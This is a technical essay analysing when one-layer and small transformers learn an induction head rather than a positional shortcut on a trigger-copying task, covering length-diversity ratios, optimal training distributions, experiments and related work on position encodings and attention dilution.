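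At a trained length, the cross terms barely affect the outcome. The token after the trigger gets share(ℓ)/K extra because it follows a trigger, and the filler at ℓ + 2 gets the same amount because that position often contained the answer in training, so the two additions cancel. Neighboring lengths add a little more because position ℓ + 3 held the answer in sequences with ℓ + 1 fillers, and position ℓ + 2 came right after the answer in those with ℓ − 1. The table implies, though the paper doesn't state it, that the shortcut takes over when a length's share passes a value between 1/(K + 1) and 1/K. This threshold is somewhat higher for layouts where the real answer is also in a position that often held answers in training.

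Whether the shortcut prevails is therefore determined separately at each length. A high R guarantees that it prevails at the length with the largest share, but it may not at other lengths. Since the shares add up to 1, fewer than K lengths can have shares above 1/K.

This example uses two triggers and the earlier mixture, in which half the sequences have ℓ = 10 and half have ℓ = 40. The shares are 0.78 and 0.22, one above and one below the critical range of one third to one half. In the tests below, the first trigger comes after three fillers, so the answer is at position 5. The scores are sums of the strengths in the table above, without the smaller corrections.

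| Total tokens | In training? | Score of the answer | Highest score elsewhere | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Yes, with ℓ = 10 | 0.89 | 1.17, at positions 12 and 13 | Copies a filler |
| 83 | Yes, with ℓ = 40 | 0.61 | 0.39, at positions 12 and 13 | Correct |
| 60 | No | 0.50 | 0.39, at positions 12 and 13 | Correct |

By the simple criterion R > 1/K, this training distribution is too skewed, because R is 0.78 and 1/K is 0.5. The model does fail on new layouts with 23 tokens, even though half of its training data had that length. It should still get a rearranged 83-token sequence right, as well as a 60-token sequence, although its training data had no sequences of that length.

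### Lengths that training never included

As in the last row of the example, both links from position T have zero strength whenever no training sequence had the same total length as the test sequence. Only the two links from the trigger remain. Both contain the factor 1/K, so the number of triggers cancels and the 1/K threshold does not affect the outcome.

The outcome now depends on whether the induction head, with strength 1/K, is stronger than the pull of positions that contained answers in training. The strongest such pull, at position j + 2, is (share(j) + share(j − 1))/K. Two shares can't add up to more than 1, so the induction head is stronger unless one length, or two neighboring lengths, hold nearly all of the weighted probability. A fairly mild spread of lengths should be enough for the model to copy correctly at new lengths, even when R is far too high for it to handle new layouts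 at its most common length. Kawata and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. It is an inference from the score formula in their proof, and it holds only if the smaller corrections in that formula don't cancel the induction head's advantage.

They do matter when every training sequence has the same length. The share of that length is then 1, and at any new length the trigger is linked as strongly to positions ℓ + 2 and ℓ + 3 as to the token after its earlier occurrence. The formula's next-largest term, about 2/T times the size of the largest, favors the fixed positions over an answer within the trained range. Such a model would copy the token at position ℓ + 2 from a sequence of any length. This shortcut ignores the position of the second trigger, unlike the one in the earlier section, which finds the middle of the sequence.

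The researchers expect an error of this kind, in which the model keeps returning to the answer position of the shortest training sequences, and expect it more often with few triggers. Both expectations fit the table of links. When all lengths are equally common, the shortest has the largest share because of the inverse weights. With few triggers, the pull of fixed positions, which contains the factor 1/K, is closer in strength to the main shortcut. Under the formula alone, however, this error wins only in the extreme case of one or two lengths. If it is more widespread in trained models, something outside the formula must contribute, such as noise from a limited training set.

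The favorable result at new lengths also depends on the weights starting at zero. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) studies an attention score that is the sum of a content part and a position part, with no cross terms. Han, Chai and Wang show that when a model learns a separate vector for each absolute position, training on shorter sequences leaves the position part undetermined at the new positions. In their experiments, the model still solved an induction task at longer lengths by using the content part, even where the position part was of no use.

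In Kawata's model, any matrix row that training never reaches stays at zero, so it adds nothing to the scores that could offset the content link. Real transformers start from random weights, so those rows contain random numbers. These might be too small to matter next to a strong induction head, but the max-sum theorem doesn't guarantee this because it assumes the rows start at zero.

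## Which length distributions meet the condition

With K triggers, the induction head outweighs the positional shortcut when R is below about 1/K, so a length distribution with a given R can support up to about 1/R triggers. This limit, 1/R, is also the effective number of lengths in the distribution. It is 8 when eight lengths have equal shares of the weighted total, and close to 1 when one of them dominates.

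| Filler lengths in training | R | 1/R | R with 2ℓ + 3 in place of ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One length only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform on 1 to 8 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| Uniform on 9 to 16 | 0.17 | 6.0 | 0.16 |
| Probability proportional to length, 1 to 8 | 0.125 | 8 | 0.15 |
| 90% at 3, 1% at each of 4 to 13 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| 90% at 13, 1% at each of 3 to 12 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 0.83 |

For the uniform distribution on 1 to 8, the weighted values are in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/8, which add up to 2.72. Length 1 contributes 1 of that, so R = 1/2.72 = 0.37, although only one sequence in eight has this length. For the uniform distribution on 9 to 16, the weighted values are closer together, running from 1/9 to 1/16, and R = 0.111/0.663 = 0.17. R approaches 1/8 as the range moves to longer lengths, and is 0.129 on 101 to 108.

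When probability is proportional to length, the factor ℓ in q(ℓ) cancels the factor 1/ℓ. All eight weighted values are then equal, and R is exactly 1/8.

The last column uses the total number of tokens instead of ℓ. At lengths 1 and 2 the two versions of R can differ by more than a factor of 1.5, because the two triggers and the answer make up a large part of such a short sequence. The rows that start at 1 only illustrate the formula, since the theorems don't cover lengths below 4.

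### Why a thin tail barely helps

The last two distributions in the table each have eleven lengths, and yet they can support only one trigger. Suppose one length, a, has probability p and also the largest weighted value. Let h be the harmonic mean of the other lengths, which is 1 divided by the average of their inverses. Then

R/(1 − R) = p/(1 − p) × h/a

With 90 percent at length 3, p/(1 − p) is 9. The harmonic mean of 4 to 13 is 7.4, so h/a is about 2.5. The product of these two ratios is 22, so R = 22/23 = 0.96. With 90 percent at length 13, h/a is 6.2/13 = 0.48, the product is 4.3, and R is 0.81.

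The number of rare lengths doesn't appear in this formula, so ten rare lengths lower R no more than a single one with the same total probability and harmonic mean. R depends on how much probability moves from the common length to other lengths, and on whether those are shorter or longer.

The two distributions are mirror images, but the one skewed toward short lengths is worse. Its rare sequences are longer than its common ones, so each rare sequence changes the weights less. With two triggers, R has to fall to about one half. The common length can then have at most 29 percent of the sequences if it is 3 and the rest are spread evenly over lengths 4 to 13, but up to 68 percent if it is 13 and the rest are spread evenly over lengths 3 to 12.

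Adding a few very long sequences to mostly short data does even less. The earlier mixture of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens would have an R of 0.99 if those were filler lengths, even though it is nearly balanced when counted by tokens.

### At least as many lengths as triggers

Suppose m different lengths occur in training. A sum of m terms is at most m times its largest term, so

sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ ≤ m × (largest q(ℓ)/ℓ)

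R = (largest q(ℓ)/ℓ) ÷ (sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ) ≥ 1/m

The two sides are equal only when all the weighted values are equal, that is, when probability is proportional to length.

If R must be at most 1/K, the training data therefore need at least K different lengths. If the true threshold is a fixed multiple of 1/K, the number of lengths still has to grow in proportion to the number of triggers. With 50 triggers and 20 lengths, for example, R is at least 0.05 whatever the probabilities of those lengths, while the simple comparison of signals requires R to be at most 0.02.

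When the weighted shares are equal, each positional link gets 1/m of the total training signal and each induction link gets 1/K, so the model learns the rule that divides its signal among fewer links.

Having K lengths is necessary but far from sufficient, as the two skewed distributions show.

### Width, variance and entropy

Kawata and colleagues describe R as a measure of diversity. More familiar measures can't replace it, because distributions that score the same on them can have quite different values of R.

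The uniform distributions on 1 to 8 and on 9 to 16 are the clearest pair that differ in R despite having the same width (eight lengths), variance (5.25) and entropy (3 bits). Entropy measures how unpredictable the length of a random sequence is. Their values of R are 0.37 and 0.17, so by the simple comparison the first can support two triggers and the second five. The mirror-image pair also agrees on all three measures, but its values of R are 0.96 and 0.81.

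Entropy can even rank two distributions in the wrong order. Changing a uniform distribution on lengths 1 to 8 so that probability is proportional to length lowers the entropy from 3 bits to 2.79, but improves R by lowering it from 0.37 to 0.125.

Variance is an even worse guide to R. If half the sequences have ℓ = 4 and half have ℓ = 100, the variance is 2,304, hundreds of times the variance for lengths from 9 to 16. But R is 0.96, because the short sequences account for nearly all of the weighted total. Multiplying every length by ten raises the variance a hundredfold but leaves R unchanged, since all the weighted values shrink by the same factor. For a uniform distribution, adding ten to every length lowers R without changing the variance.

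R also doesn't depend on how far apart the lengths are. Lengths of 9 and 10 count as two lengths, just as 9 and 900 do. This follows from the model's one-hot position vectors, which are orthogonal even for neighboring positions. In a model where neighboring positions have similar vectors, R might overestimate the benefit of training on nearly equal lengths.

### Starting longer instead of spreading wider

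Widening the range of lengths can be a very inefficient way to diversify training data, as Example 3 in Kawata's paper shows. When all lengths from 1 to m are equally common, R is 1 divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. That sum grows logarithmically, by about 0.69 each time m doubles. It has to reach K for R to fall to 1/K, so m has to grow exponentially with the number of triggers.

If the range starts at length a instead, the sum of the inverses has to reach only K/a, because the shortest length contributes 1/a. When a equals K, the sum has to reach 1, so the range has to extend to about 2.7 times its starting length, which takes about 1.7 × K lengths. The numbers below are the smallest uniform ranges with R at most 1/K.

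| Triggers | Lengths needed from 1 | From 1, with 2ℓ + 3 in place of ℓ | Lengths needed from K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | 9 | 7 (4 to 10) |
| 8 | 1,674 | 48 | 13 (8 to 20) |
| 10 | 12,367 | 109 | 17 (10 to 26) |
| 20 | 272 million | about 6,000 | 34 (20 to 53) |

In the third column, where the formula uses the total token count 2ℓ + 3, the number of lengths still grows exponentially when the lengths start at 1, but each extra trigger multiplies it by about 1.5 instead of 2.7. The conclusion of Example 3 holds either way, but the numbers in the second column are so large partly because they use ℓ in place of 2ℓ + 3, an approximation that is least accurate for the shortest sequences.

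If a range starts at 4, the shortest length the theorems allow, its longest length still has to grow exponentially with the number of triggers. With 20 triggers, it has to be about 520. The exponential growth disappears only if the starting length also rises with the number of triggers.

Very wide ranges also conflict with another assumption of the theorems, that sequences are much shorter than N/K², where N is the vocabulary size and K is the number of triggers. With ten triggers, a range from 1 to 12,367 includes sequences of 24,737 tokens, so the vocabulary must be much larger than 2.5 million. For the range from 10 to 26, it only needs to be much larger than 5,500.

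Widening the range also gives diminishing returns in a larger model. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, trained eight-layer transformers to copy ten tokens after a delay drawn uniformly from a range that started at 0 and ended at 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50. Wider ranges improved accuracy at longer, unseen delays, but less than proportionally. This resembles the slow fall of R, which halves from 0.44 to 0.22 when a uniform range grows from 1–5 to 1–50. The support is weak because Nevermann and Gros tested longer delays, not new layouts, and widening their range always also raised the longest delay.

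### The cheapest distribution that meets the condition

Long sequences lower R but cost more to process. For eight triggers, a uniform range that starts at 80 needs only nine lengths, 80 to 88, but its mean squared length is about 7,060. The figure for the range from 8 to 20 is 210. Since attention takes computation proportional to the square of the sequence length, Kawata and colleagues looked for the distribution with the lowest mean squared length that still satisfies R ≤ 1/K:

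- minimize the sum of q(ℓ) × ℓ² over lengths from 1 to some maximum U, which is at least K;
- keep every q(ℓ)/ℓ at or below 1/K of the sum of all the q(ℓ)/ℓ;
- keep the probabilities nonnegative, with a total of 1.

The second line is the condition on R, written without a ratio. In this form the problem is a linear program, meaning that both the quantity to minimize and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Proposition 8 gives its only solution. Probability rises in proportion to length up to ℓ = K and is zero beyond that:

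q(ℓ) = ℓ ÷ (K(K + 1)/2) for ℓ from 1 to K

With eight triggers, lengths 1 through 8 have probabilities 1/36, 2/36 and so on up to 8/36, so fewer than 3 percent of sequences have length 1 and 22 percent have length 8. The mean squared length is K(K + 1)/2 = 36, about a sixth of the 210 for the uniform range from 8 to 20. Among uniform ranges that meet the condition, 7 to 20 has the lowest mean squared length, 198.5.

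No length may have more than 1/K of the weighted total, so at least K lengths must occur. If exactly K occur, each must have exactly 1/K, so probability must be proportional to length, and the K shortest lengths are best. It is less obvious that no mixture of more than K lengths does better. Kawata proves this by checking the standard optimality conditions for a linear program, but a shorter argument gives the same result.

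Let s(ℓ) be the weighted share of length ℓ. Then q(ℓ) is proportional to ℓ × s(ℓ), and the mean squared length is the sum of s(ℓ) × ℓ³ divided by the sum of s(ℓ) × ℓ. With eight triggers, a distribution that costs less than 36 would need a negative sum of s(ℓ) × (ℓ³ − 36ℓ). The factor in brackets has these values:

| ℓ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
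| ℓ³ − 36ℓ | −35 | −64 | −81 | −80 | −55 | 0 | 91 | 224 | 405 |

No share can exceed 1/8, so the sum is smallest when the eight lengths with the lowest values each have a share of 1/8. Those are lengths 1 to 8, since longer lengths have higher values. Their values add up to zero, so no distribution can go below 36.

The argument depends only on longer sequences requiring more compute. The same distribution therefore also requires the least compute if compute grows in proportion to length, as it roughly does when each token attends only a fixed distance back.

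### What the cost calculation leaves out

The solution uses lengths 1 to 3, which the theorems exclude. If the shortest allowed length is 4, the distribution for eight triggers with the lowest mean squared length still makes probability proportional to length, but on 4 to 11. Its mean squared length is 72, twice the previous value but about a third of the uniform range's. The original solution also uses ℓ where the trained weights contain 2ℓ + 3, so it narrowly misses the condition under the more exact version of R, with a value of 0.15 instead of 0.125. Making probability proportional to 2ℓ + 3 removes this error.

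The objective counts the cost of one sequence and not the number of sequences that training needs. Kawata and colleagues note that including sample complexity could change the answer. Their own bound suggests that it doesn't. In Theorem 6, the larger of the two sample requirements, the one for the value matrix, depends on the length distribution through

(sum of √q(ℓ))² ÷ (average of 1/ℓ)²

This is about 150 for the optimal distribution with eight triggers and about 2,180 for the uniform range from 8 to 20. The cheaper distribution therefore also needs about 15 times fewer sequences, mainly because short sequences give a stronger signal. Written in terms of the weighted shares, the number of sequences times the cost per sequence is proportional to

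(sum of √(s(ℓ) × ℓ))² × (sum of s(ℓ) × ℓ³)

Both factors are smallest when the K shortest lengths have equal shares, so the solution of Proposition 8 also minimizes the total cost of the value step. This is an inference from an upper bound that looks far from tight, and training may need samples in different proportions. The formula also doesn't cover tasks in which a longer sequence provides more evidence. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) addresses the trade-off between a few long strings and many short ones.

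The unknown constant in the threshold matters more. The linear program uses 1/K exactly, but the true threshold may be a multiple of it. At R = 1/K the simple comparison of signals gives a tie, so the optimal distribution has no margin for error. If the condition were R ≤ 1/m for some m > K, the solution would have the same shape on lengths 1 to m, with a mean squared length of m(m + 1)/2. For eight triggers, halving the threshold to 1/16 raises the mean squared length from 36 to 136. The proof guarantees generalization with eight triggers only when R is at most about 1/155, which requires at least 155 different lengths and a mean squared length of about 12,000.

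## Experiments on the copying task and the limits of the theorem

Kawata and colleagues tested their prediction on the one-layer transformer from the theorems, trained with a single large gradient step on each matrix, and on a three-layer model trained in the ordinary way. In both models, more varied filler lengths caused a shift from the positional shortcut toward the general rule. The evidence is weaker for the predicted threshold, R of about 1/K, where K is the number of triggers.

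### One layer, one step per matrix

Heat maps of the trained key-query matrix show the change directly. With 16 tokens, two triggers and ℓ = 3 in every sequence, R is 1, and the strongest link by far runs from position 9 to position 5. When ℓ is drawn uniformly from 3 to 8, R falls to 0.27, and the map shows six weaker positional links, ranging from 9→5 to 19→10, all weaker than the induction signal. The simple comparison of signals gives the same order, with the strongest positional link twice as strong as an induction link in the first case and about half as strong in the second.

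These settings violate the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires sequences much shorter than N/K², which is 4 tokens here, but the shortest sequence has 9. It also allows only a learning rate of constant order for the value matrix, and the experiments used 1,000. The transition still appeared, so the assumptions may matter more for the proof than for the behavior.

To map the transition, the researchers trained a separate model on each of the 78 ranges of filler lengths with a minimum and a larger maximum between 3 and 15. Each model saw 8,192 training sequences and was tested on 1,024 sequences in new layouts. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a different number of triggers. For a fixed minimum, accuracy tended to rise with the maximum. With more triggers, the models needed a larger maximum to generalize.

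Both trends agree with the theory, but a map with two trigger counts can't establish that the threshold is proportional to 1/K. The map is also limited by its length ranges. The lowest R is 0.16, for lengths 6 to 15, so by the simple comparison none of the ranges supports more than six triggers.

The test sequences make the comparison with R even looser. The researchers drew each sequence's ℓ from the training range, excluding the shortest length. That length has the largest weighted share in a uniform distribution and is the only one at which the theorem guarantees failure when R is high. For example, a model trained on lengths 3 and 4 has an R of 0.57, but its test uses only ℓ = 4. The share of that length is 0.43, which is in the borderline range for two triggers, between one third and one half. The researchers also split the 2ℓ fillers unevenly, with anywhere from 1 to 2ℓ − 1 before the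 first trigger.

The test includes the small shifts of the trigger that the proof rules out. These shifts make up half of the layouts at ℓ = 4, but only 3 of 28 at ℓ = 15. Both choices probably make models trained on narrow ranges look somewhat better than they would on a test built like the proof.

### Two ways to be wrong

If a model fails because of a positional shortcut, its wrong answers should come from particular positions. The researchers measured two such signatures.

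In the *pseudo-trigger* error, the model follows the positional shortcut and returns the token in the middle of the sequence. With 3 fillers before the first trigger and 13 after the answer, it returns the token at position 10 instead of the answer at position 5. On the one-layer map, this error was most common near the diagonal, where the minimum and maximum are close together, so the training data contain few lengths.

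In the *leftmost* error, the model returns the token at the earliest answer position from training, regardless of the test sequence's length. With training lengths from 6 to 15, the earliest answer position is 8. Both errors became rarer as the maximum length increased.

Both rates include cases in which the token at the suspect position was the right answer, so they don't count only errors. For a model trained on lengths 3 and 4, the answer is at the leftmost position in one of six test layouts, so even a perfect model would have a leftmost rate of at least 17 percent. The rates are more useful for comparing regions of the map than as absolute numbers.

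The leftmost rate may also undercount the kind of error it measures. In the score formula from the proof, the strongest pull toward a fixed position is often one place further right, because that position held useful information for two neighboring training lengths. Attention there supports the token at that position and the one before it about equally, but the leftmost rate counts only the one before it.

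### Three layers and ordinary training

The three-layer experiment removes several simplifications at once.

| | Theorem | One-layer runs | Three-layer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fillers in training | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Positions | Absolute, one-hot | Absolute, one-hot | Absolute, one-hot |
| Previous token in the input vector | Yes | Yes | No |
| Initial weights | Zero | Zero | Random |
| Training | One step per matrix | One step per matrix | Many AdamW steps |
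| Triggers | Few compared with the vocabulary | Two settings | One |
| Filler lengths | At least 4 | 3 to 15 | 4 to 40 |

Each layer has one attention head with separate query and key matrices, followed by a small feedforward network. All the weights were trained together with the AdamW optimizer on 32,768 sequences with a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The minimum filler length was 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20, and the maximum increased in steps of 4, up to 40. Training stopped once the model got more than 90 percent right on 1,024 new sequences drawn from the training distribution.

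Accuracy on new layouts again rose with the diversity of lengths, and both signature errors declined. The transition was less sharp than in the one-layer model, as expected, because ordinary training lacks the very large learning rate that makes the theorem's transition sharp. A model can therefore split its attention between the two rules.

The three-layer results support R as a measure of which training data are better, but not 1/K as the value to aim for. With one trigger, 1/K is 1, and R is below 1 whenever training includes at least two lengths. The narrowest mixed range in this experiment, 4 to 8, has an R of 0.28, and the most favorable one has about 0.07. If an R below 1/K were enough, every mixed range should have led to the general rule, yet shortcut errors were still declining as the ranges widened. This doesn't contradict Theorem 5, which leaves the constant in front of 1/K open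 and whose proof guarantees success with one trigger only when R is below about 0.03.

Having only one trigger also makes the behavior harder to interpret. A model could learn to look for the token after that particular trigger without comparing the trigger with the current token. It would pass every test in the experiment without having an induction head, which matches whatever token is current. The three-layer results are accuracies and error rates, which can't distinguish the two mechanisms.

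### Which assumptions the experiment relaxes

For further work, Kawata and colleagues propose studying which positional shortcuts arise under relative encodings, how a two-layer model learns when its first layer has to recover the previous token, and how to measure biases richer than a choice between induction head and shortcut. Their list omits equal fillers and the stopping rule, which seem at least as important.

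**Equal fillers.** Every training sequence in both experiments had equal fillers, so the results don't show how many exceptions would be enough to remove the shortcut. Other work shows that a related failure can occur without equal fillers. Nevermann and Gros placed their copying tasks at random points in a 256-token window, so a token's index didn't reveal the location of its source. Models trained on delays of 15 to 25 tokens did well at those delays and worse at others. This shows a failure on unfamiliar dependency distances, but not which of two rules a model would learn when both fit its data.

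**Absolute positions.** The three-layer model keeps the one-hot position vectors, so experiments on it can't settle this question either. Under a relative encoding, a shortcut would more naturally be a fixed distance to look back, and *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports that rotary attention keeps such a distance at new lengths. The choice of encoding also affects the balance between position and content in language models. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) compares models trained at 16K tokens. The ratio of position-based to content-based retrieval was 0.30 in a model with rotary encoding throughout, and 0.14 in a model that limited some layers to nearby tokens and used no position encoding in the others. Limiting the layers without removing the encoding didn't produce this shift.

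The theorem covers only one gradient step from zero weights, but the trend also appears in the three-layer experiment, which uses random initial weights and many steps of a standard optimizer. The trend therefore isn't an artifact of stopping after one step. What happens after the model reaches 90 percent accuracy is unknown. Because the model still makes errors on familiar sequences, some of its failures on new layouts could come from incomplete learning.

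Longer training can change the outcome, as Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Models trained on few chains did well only on those chains. At around 64 training chains, error on new chains dropped abruptly. But with 128 chains, error on new chains fell at about 600 training steps and then rose again, while error on the training chains did not rise. The number of chains needed for the abrupt drop also changed with model size. If the copying task behaves similarly, a map made at one stopping point shows the boundary only for that amount of training.

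*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also finds signs of a critical level of data diversity that separates memorization from a general mechanism. The existence of some threshold therefore seems fairly robust across tasks, but its location is less robust.

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), a three-layer transformer can solve its task with any of three induction circuits, and the one it learns depends on its initial weights. The theorem removes this source of variation by starting every weight at zero.

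The three-layer model isn't given the previous token's identity and has to work it out. It still generalized better when trained on more varied lengths, so supplying that identity isn't what produces the effect. However, a model that hasn't learned to look one position back at every position could fail on some lengths for that reason alone, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these failures from those caused by the shortcut.

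### A task in which matching content is the wrong rule

The trigger task's design favors content matching because the trigger occurs exactly twice and never among the fillers, so a match is always unique. In text that repeats itself, matching can be unreliable while a rule based on position is reliable.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked models to reproduce strings of two symbols, such as 0110101. A model can find the source of each output symbol by its position in the string, or look for an earlier stretch that matches the last few symbols and copy what came next. The second method works on random strings, where long stretches rarely recur, but fails on repetitive ones. Transformers trained on random strings of up to 100 symbols copied such strings perfectly but did poorly on strings in which one symbol was much more common. Transformers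 trained on those unbalanced strings instead copied every kind of string tested almost perfectly at the trained lengths.

So the rule the models relied on again depended on the training data, this time on how repetitive the strings were, and here the shortcut was matching content. Even after training on unbalanced strings, a small model with rotary encoding used a mixture of the two rules. It attended partly to the markers around the string, which help it work out positions, and partly to similar stretches of symbols.

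In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) helped a model track position better by rotating the vectors that attention returns. Each rotation repeats after a prime number of tokens, and several together identify a token's distance from a marker. The model copied almost perfectly up to about 5,005 tokens, where the combined pattern starts over. Transformers with standard position encodings failed on long repeated strings, even at lengths within the training range.

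"Diversity" can also mean different things. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) varies the number of training examples, the vocabulary, the number of rules and how consistently a token plays the same role. Its hypothesis is that more diversity of each kind makes shortcuts less viable. In the trigger task, a greater variety of triggers has the opposite effect. R measures only the variety of lengths, and a training set that is diverse in one respect may not be diverse in others.

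I haven't found a 2026 paper that repeats the original experiments.

### No test of longer inputs

Both experiments test new layouts and longer dependency distances, but not longer inputs. Every test sequence has a total length that also occurred in training. For example, a model trained on ℓ from 3 to 8 gets test sequences of 11, 13, 15, 17 or 19 tokens. In testing, as many as 15 fillers can separate the answer from the second trigger, compared with at most 8 in training.

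The theorem also covers total lengths that never occurred in training, and the score formula suggests that a one-layer model should handle these more easily than new layouts at a common training length. Testing the same models on sequences of 12 or 60 tokens would be an easy way to check this. The three-layer model, which starts from random weights, may well behave differently.

Wen and colleagues tested four standard ways of handling position on the two-symbol copying task, including using no positional encoding. Every model that copied almost perfectly within the trained lengths, up to 100 symbols, failed on longer strings.

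## Position encodings and rarely trained positions

A skewed length distribution also does harm without any shortcut. Some transformers store a learned vector for every absolute position. The vector for position j changes only when a training sequence has at least j tokens, because shorter sequences never use it and give it no gradient.

Suppose 90 percent of the training sequences have at most 128 tokens, and the other 10 percent are spread evenly over lengths from 129 to 512. Of those 384 lengths, 13 (500 to 512) reach position 500, so about 0.3 percent of the sequences (10% × 13/384) train that position.

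| Position | Share of sequences that train it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 129 | 10% |
| 320 | 5% |
| 500 | 0.34% |
| 512 | 0.03% |

With batches of 32 sequences, about one training step in ten updates position 500, and one in 120 updates position 512. The resulting damage occurs at rare lengths, whereas the positional shortcut is strongest at the most common length.

Packing removes this imbalance if the position count runs through the whole window, since every window then trains every position. If developers restart the count at each document, as Reflection AI does, how often each position is trained depends on document lengths again. Half of the documents in C4 have 244 tokens or fewer, so at most half of them would train position 245 in a learned table.

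### Random padding

Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023), in *A Frustratingly Easy Improvement for Position Embeddings via Random Padding*, measured how unevenly position vectors are trained in BERT, an early language model with a learned vector for each of 512 positions. They trained BERT further to answer questions by marking a span of a passage. Padding tokens, which training ignores, filled any input shorter than 512 tokens, so the vector for position 511 changed at only 62.58 percent of training steps, while the vector for position 0 changed at every step.

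F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers, was 65.4 percent for answers in the first 128 positions and 57.0 to 58.5 percent in each of the next three blocks of 128 positions.

Tao's team concedes that this comparison isn't strictly fair, since the quarters contain different questions. The scores also don't follow the update counts closely, because nearly all of the drop comes after the first quarter, while updates probably become rarer more gradually. BERT's original training may explain the pattern better. It used sequences of 128 tokens for 90 percent of its steps, so the later position vectors would have started with much less training.

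The remedy, random padding, moves a random number of padding tokens from the end of the input to just after the start marker during training. The question and passage stay together but shift to later positions, so training also updates the later position vectors. At test time the input has its usual layout.

Tao's team trained models on passages of about 100 words and tested them on passages of 100 to 800 words. Random padding raised F1 from 58.8 to 59.8 percent for BERT and by about 1.4 points for the later models RoBERTa and ELECTRA. BERT's gain came from answers beyond the first 100 tokens, where F1 rose from 39.7 to 43.4 percent, while F1 on earlier answers fell slightly, from 71.9 to 71.1 percent. Random padding made no difference on the NewsQA dataset, whose passages mostly fill all 512 positions, as one would expect if the method works by training neglected positions.

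Training on longer passages helped much more. BERT trained on 400-word passages without random padding reached 51.5 percent on the same late answers, so random padding closed only about a third of the gap. One likely reason is that padding shifts the whole input without changing the distances between its tokens, so the model trains on position 400 but never on a question 400 tokens away from its answer.

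### Retrieval from a fixed distance

A learned position table fails completely at positions that never appear in training, while some relative encodings keep working. Singh, Mishra and Raut study this difference on a very small task in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*. The model sees a sequence of random tokens from a vocabulary of 20 and must output the token K places before the last one. The answer depends only on position, so the model cannot find it by matching content.

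The researchers trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on lengths drawn evenly from 8 to 16 and tested it on lengths up to 48. With K = 1, averaged over eight runs, accuracy under rotary encoding (RoPE) fell from 1.00 at length 12 to 0.83 at length 48. With a learned absolute position table, accuracy was 1.00 at the training lengths and about 0.07 beyond them, where guessing gives 0.05.

The absolute model was perfect at 16 tokens, even though only one training sequence in nine was that long. Training used about a million sequences, so more than 100,000 of them reached the last position. In the earlier example, only about 3,500 of a million sequences would reach position 500. The number of updates a position gets probably matters more than the share of sequences that reach it, but this experiment has no rarely updated positions, only well-trained and untrained ones.

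### Why rotary scores depend only on distance

RoPE splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position n it turns the arrow by n × θ, where θ is a fixed angle for that pair. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the query's arrow starts at angle a and the key's at angle b, then with the query at position n and the key at position t, the angle between them is

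(a + nθ) − (b + tθ) = (a − b) + (n − t)θ

The positions appear only as their difference, n − t. The full attention score is a sum over all pairs, so it also depends only on this distance and the content of the two tokens, not on their absolute positions.

Training can use this to select a distance. Suppose θ = 20° and K = 2, and the query's arrow starts at 0° and the key's at 40°. With the query at position 5 and the key at position 3, both arrows point to 100°, so the score is at its maximum. At positions 105 and 103, both point to 2,100°, so they line up again. This pair would also line up with the key 20 tokens back, because 18 further steps make a full turn, but pairs with other values of θ generally don't line up there.

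Singh and colleagues prove that the average score reaches its highest possible value at distance K only if every pair lines up in this way. The trained models came close, with 80 to 86 percent of the squared length of the query and key vectors lying along a direction shared by all tokens for K = 2 and K = 3, compared with 1.6 percent without a shared direction. The head's scores therefore depend little on which tokens it compares. The head favored distance K in every run and at every length.

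Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, found similar heads in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. These heads attend a fixed number of tokens back, even on random prompts. Their queries and keys are nearly the same for all tokens, so RoPE alone determines where they attend. In the Qwen model, some heads attend 0, 1 or 2 tokens back and others more than 500.

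A rule that depends on distance can still fail on longer sequences, because they contain distances that were never scored in training, and one of these could score higher than K. This seems to have happened when Singh's team removed the softmax and used the raw scores as attention weights. The rotary head's accuracy was still 0.96 at length 16, but it was 0.07 at length 48.

### Attention dilution

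A head can prefer the right distance and still lose accuracy, because the softmax divides attention among more tokens as the sequence grows. Let L be the number of tokens, and let r be the average of exp(score of another token − score of the target) over the other L − 1 tokens. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the target's exponential gives

weight of the target = 1 / (1 + (L − 1) × r)

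If r stays roughly constant, the inverse of the target's weight grows linearly with length. The measured weights fit such a line fairly well, with R² between 0.91 and 0.94. The slope for K = 2 was 0.0067, which equals e⁻⁵, the slope that a score lead of 5 over every other token would give. The target's weight was 0.83 at length 16 and 0.69 at length 48. If the line held to 1,000 tokens, the weight there would be about 0.13.

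Accuracy can stay high while the attention weight on the target falls, because the remaining attention goes to random tokens whose contributions mostly cancel. With K = 2, accuracy was still 1.00 at length 48. It dropped to 0.83 with K = 1, where the slope was three times as steep. K = 1 is unusual because the target is right next to the last token. The shared direction then favors the last token itself, and the head must also use token content to avoid copying it.

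Dilution is slower with larger vectors because more pairs make a sharper peak. The slope was 0.0171 with vectors of 32 numbers and 0.0004 with 128. Splitting the same 64 numbers among four heads lowered the average peak weight at length 48 from 0.69 to 0.30. A rotary model can therefore fail on long inputs even though its rule for choosing a distance is intact.

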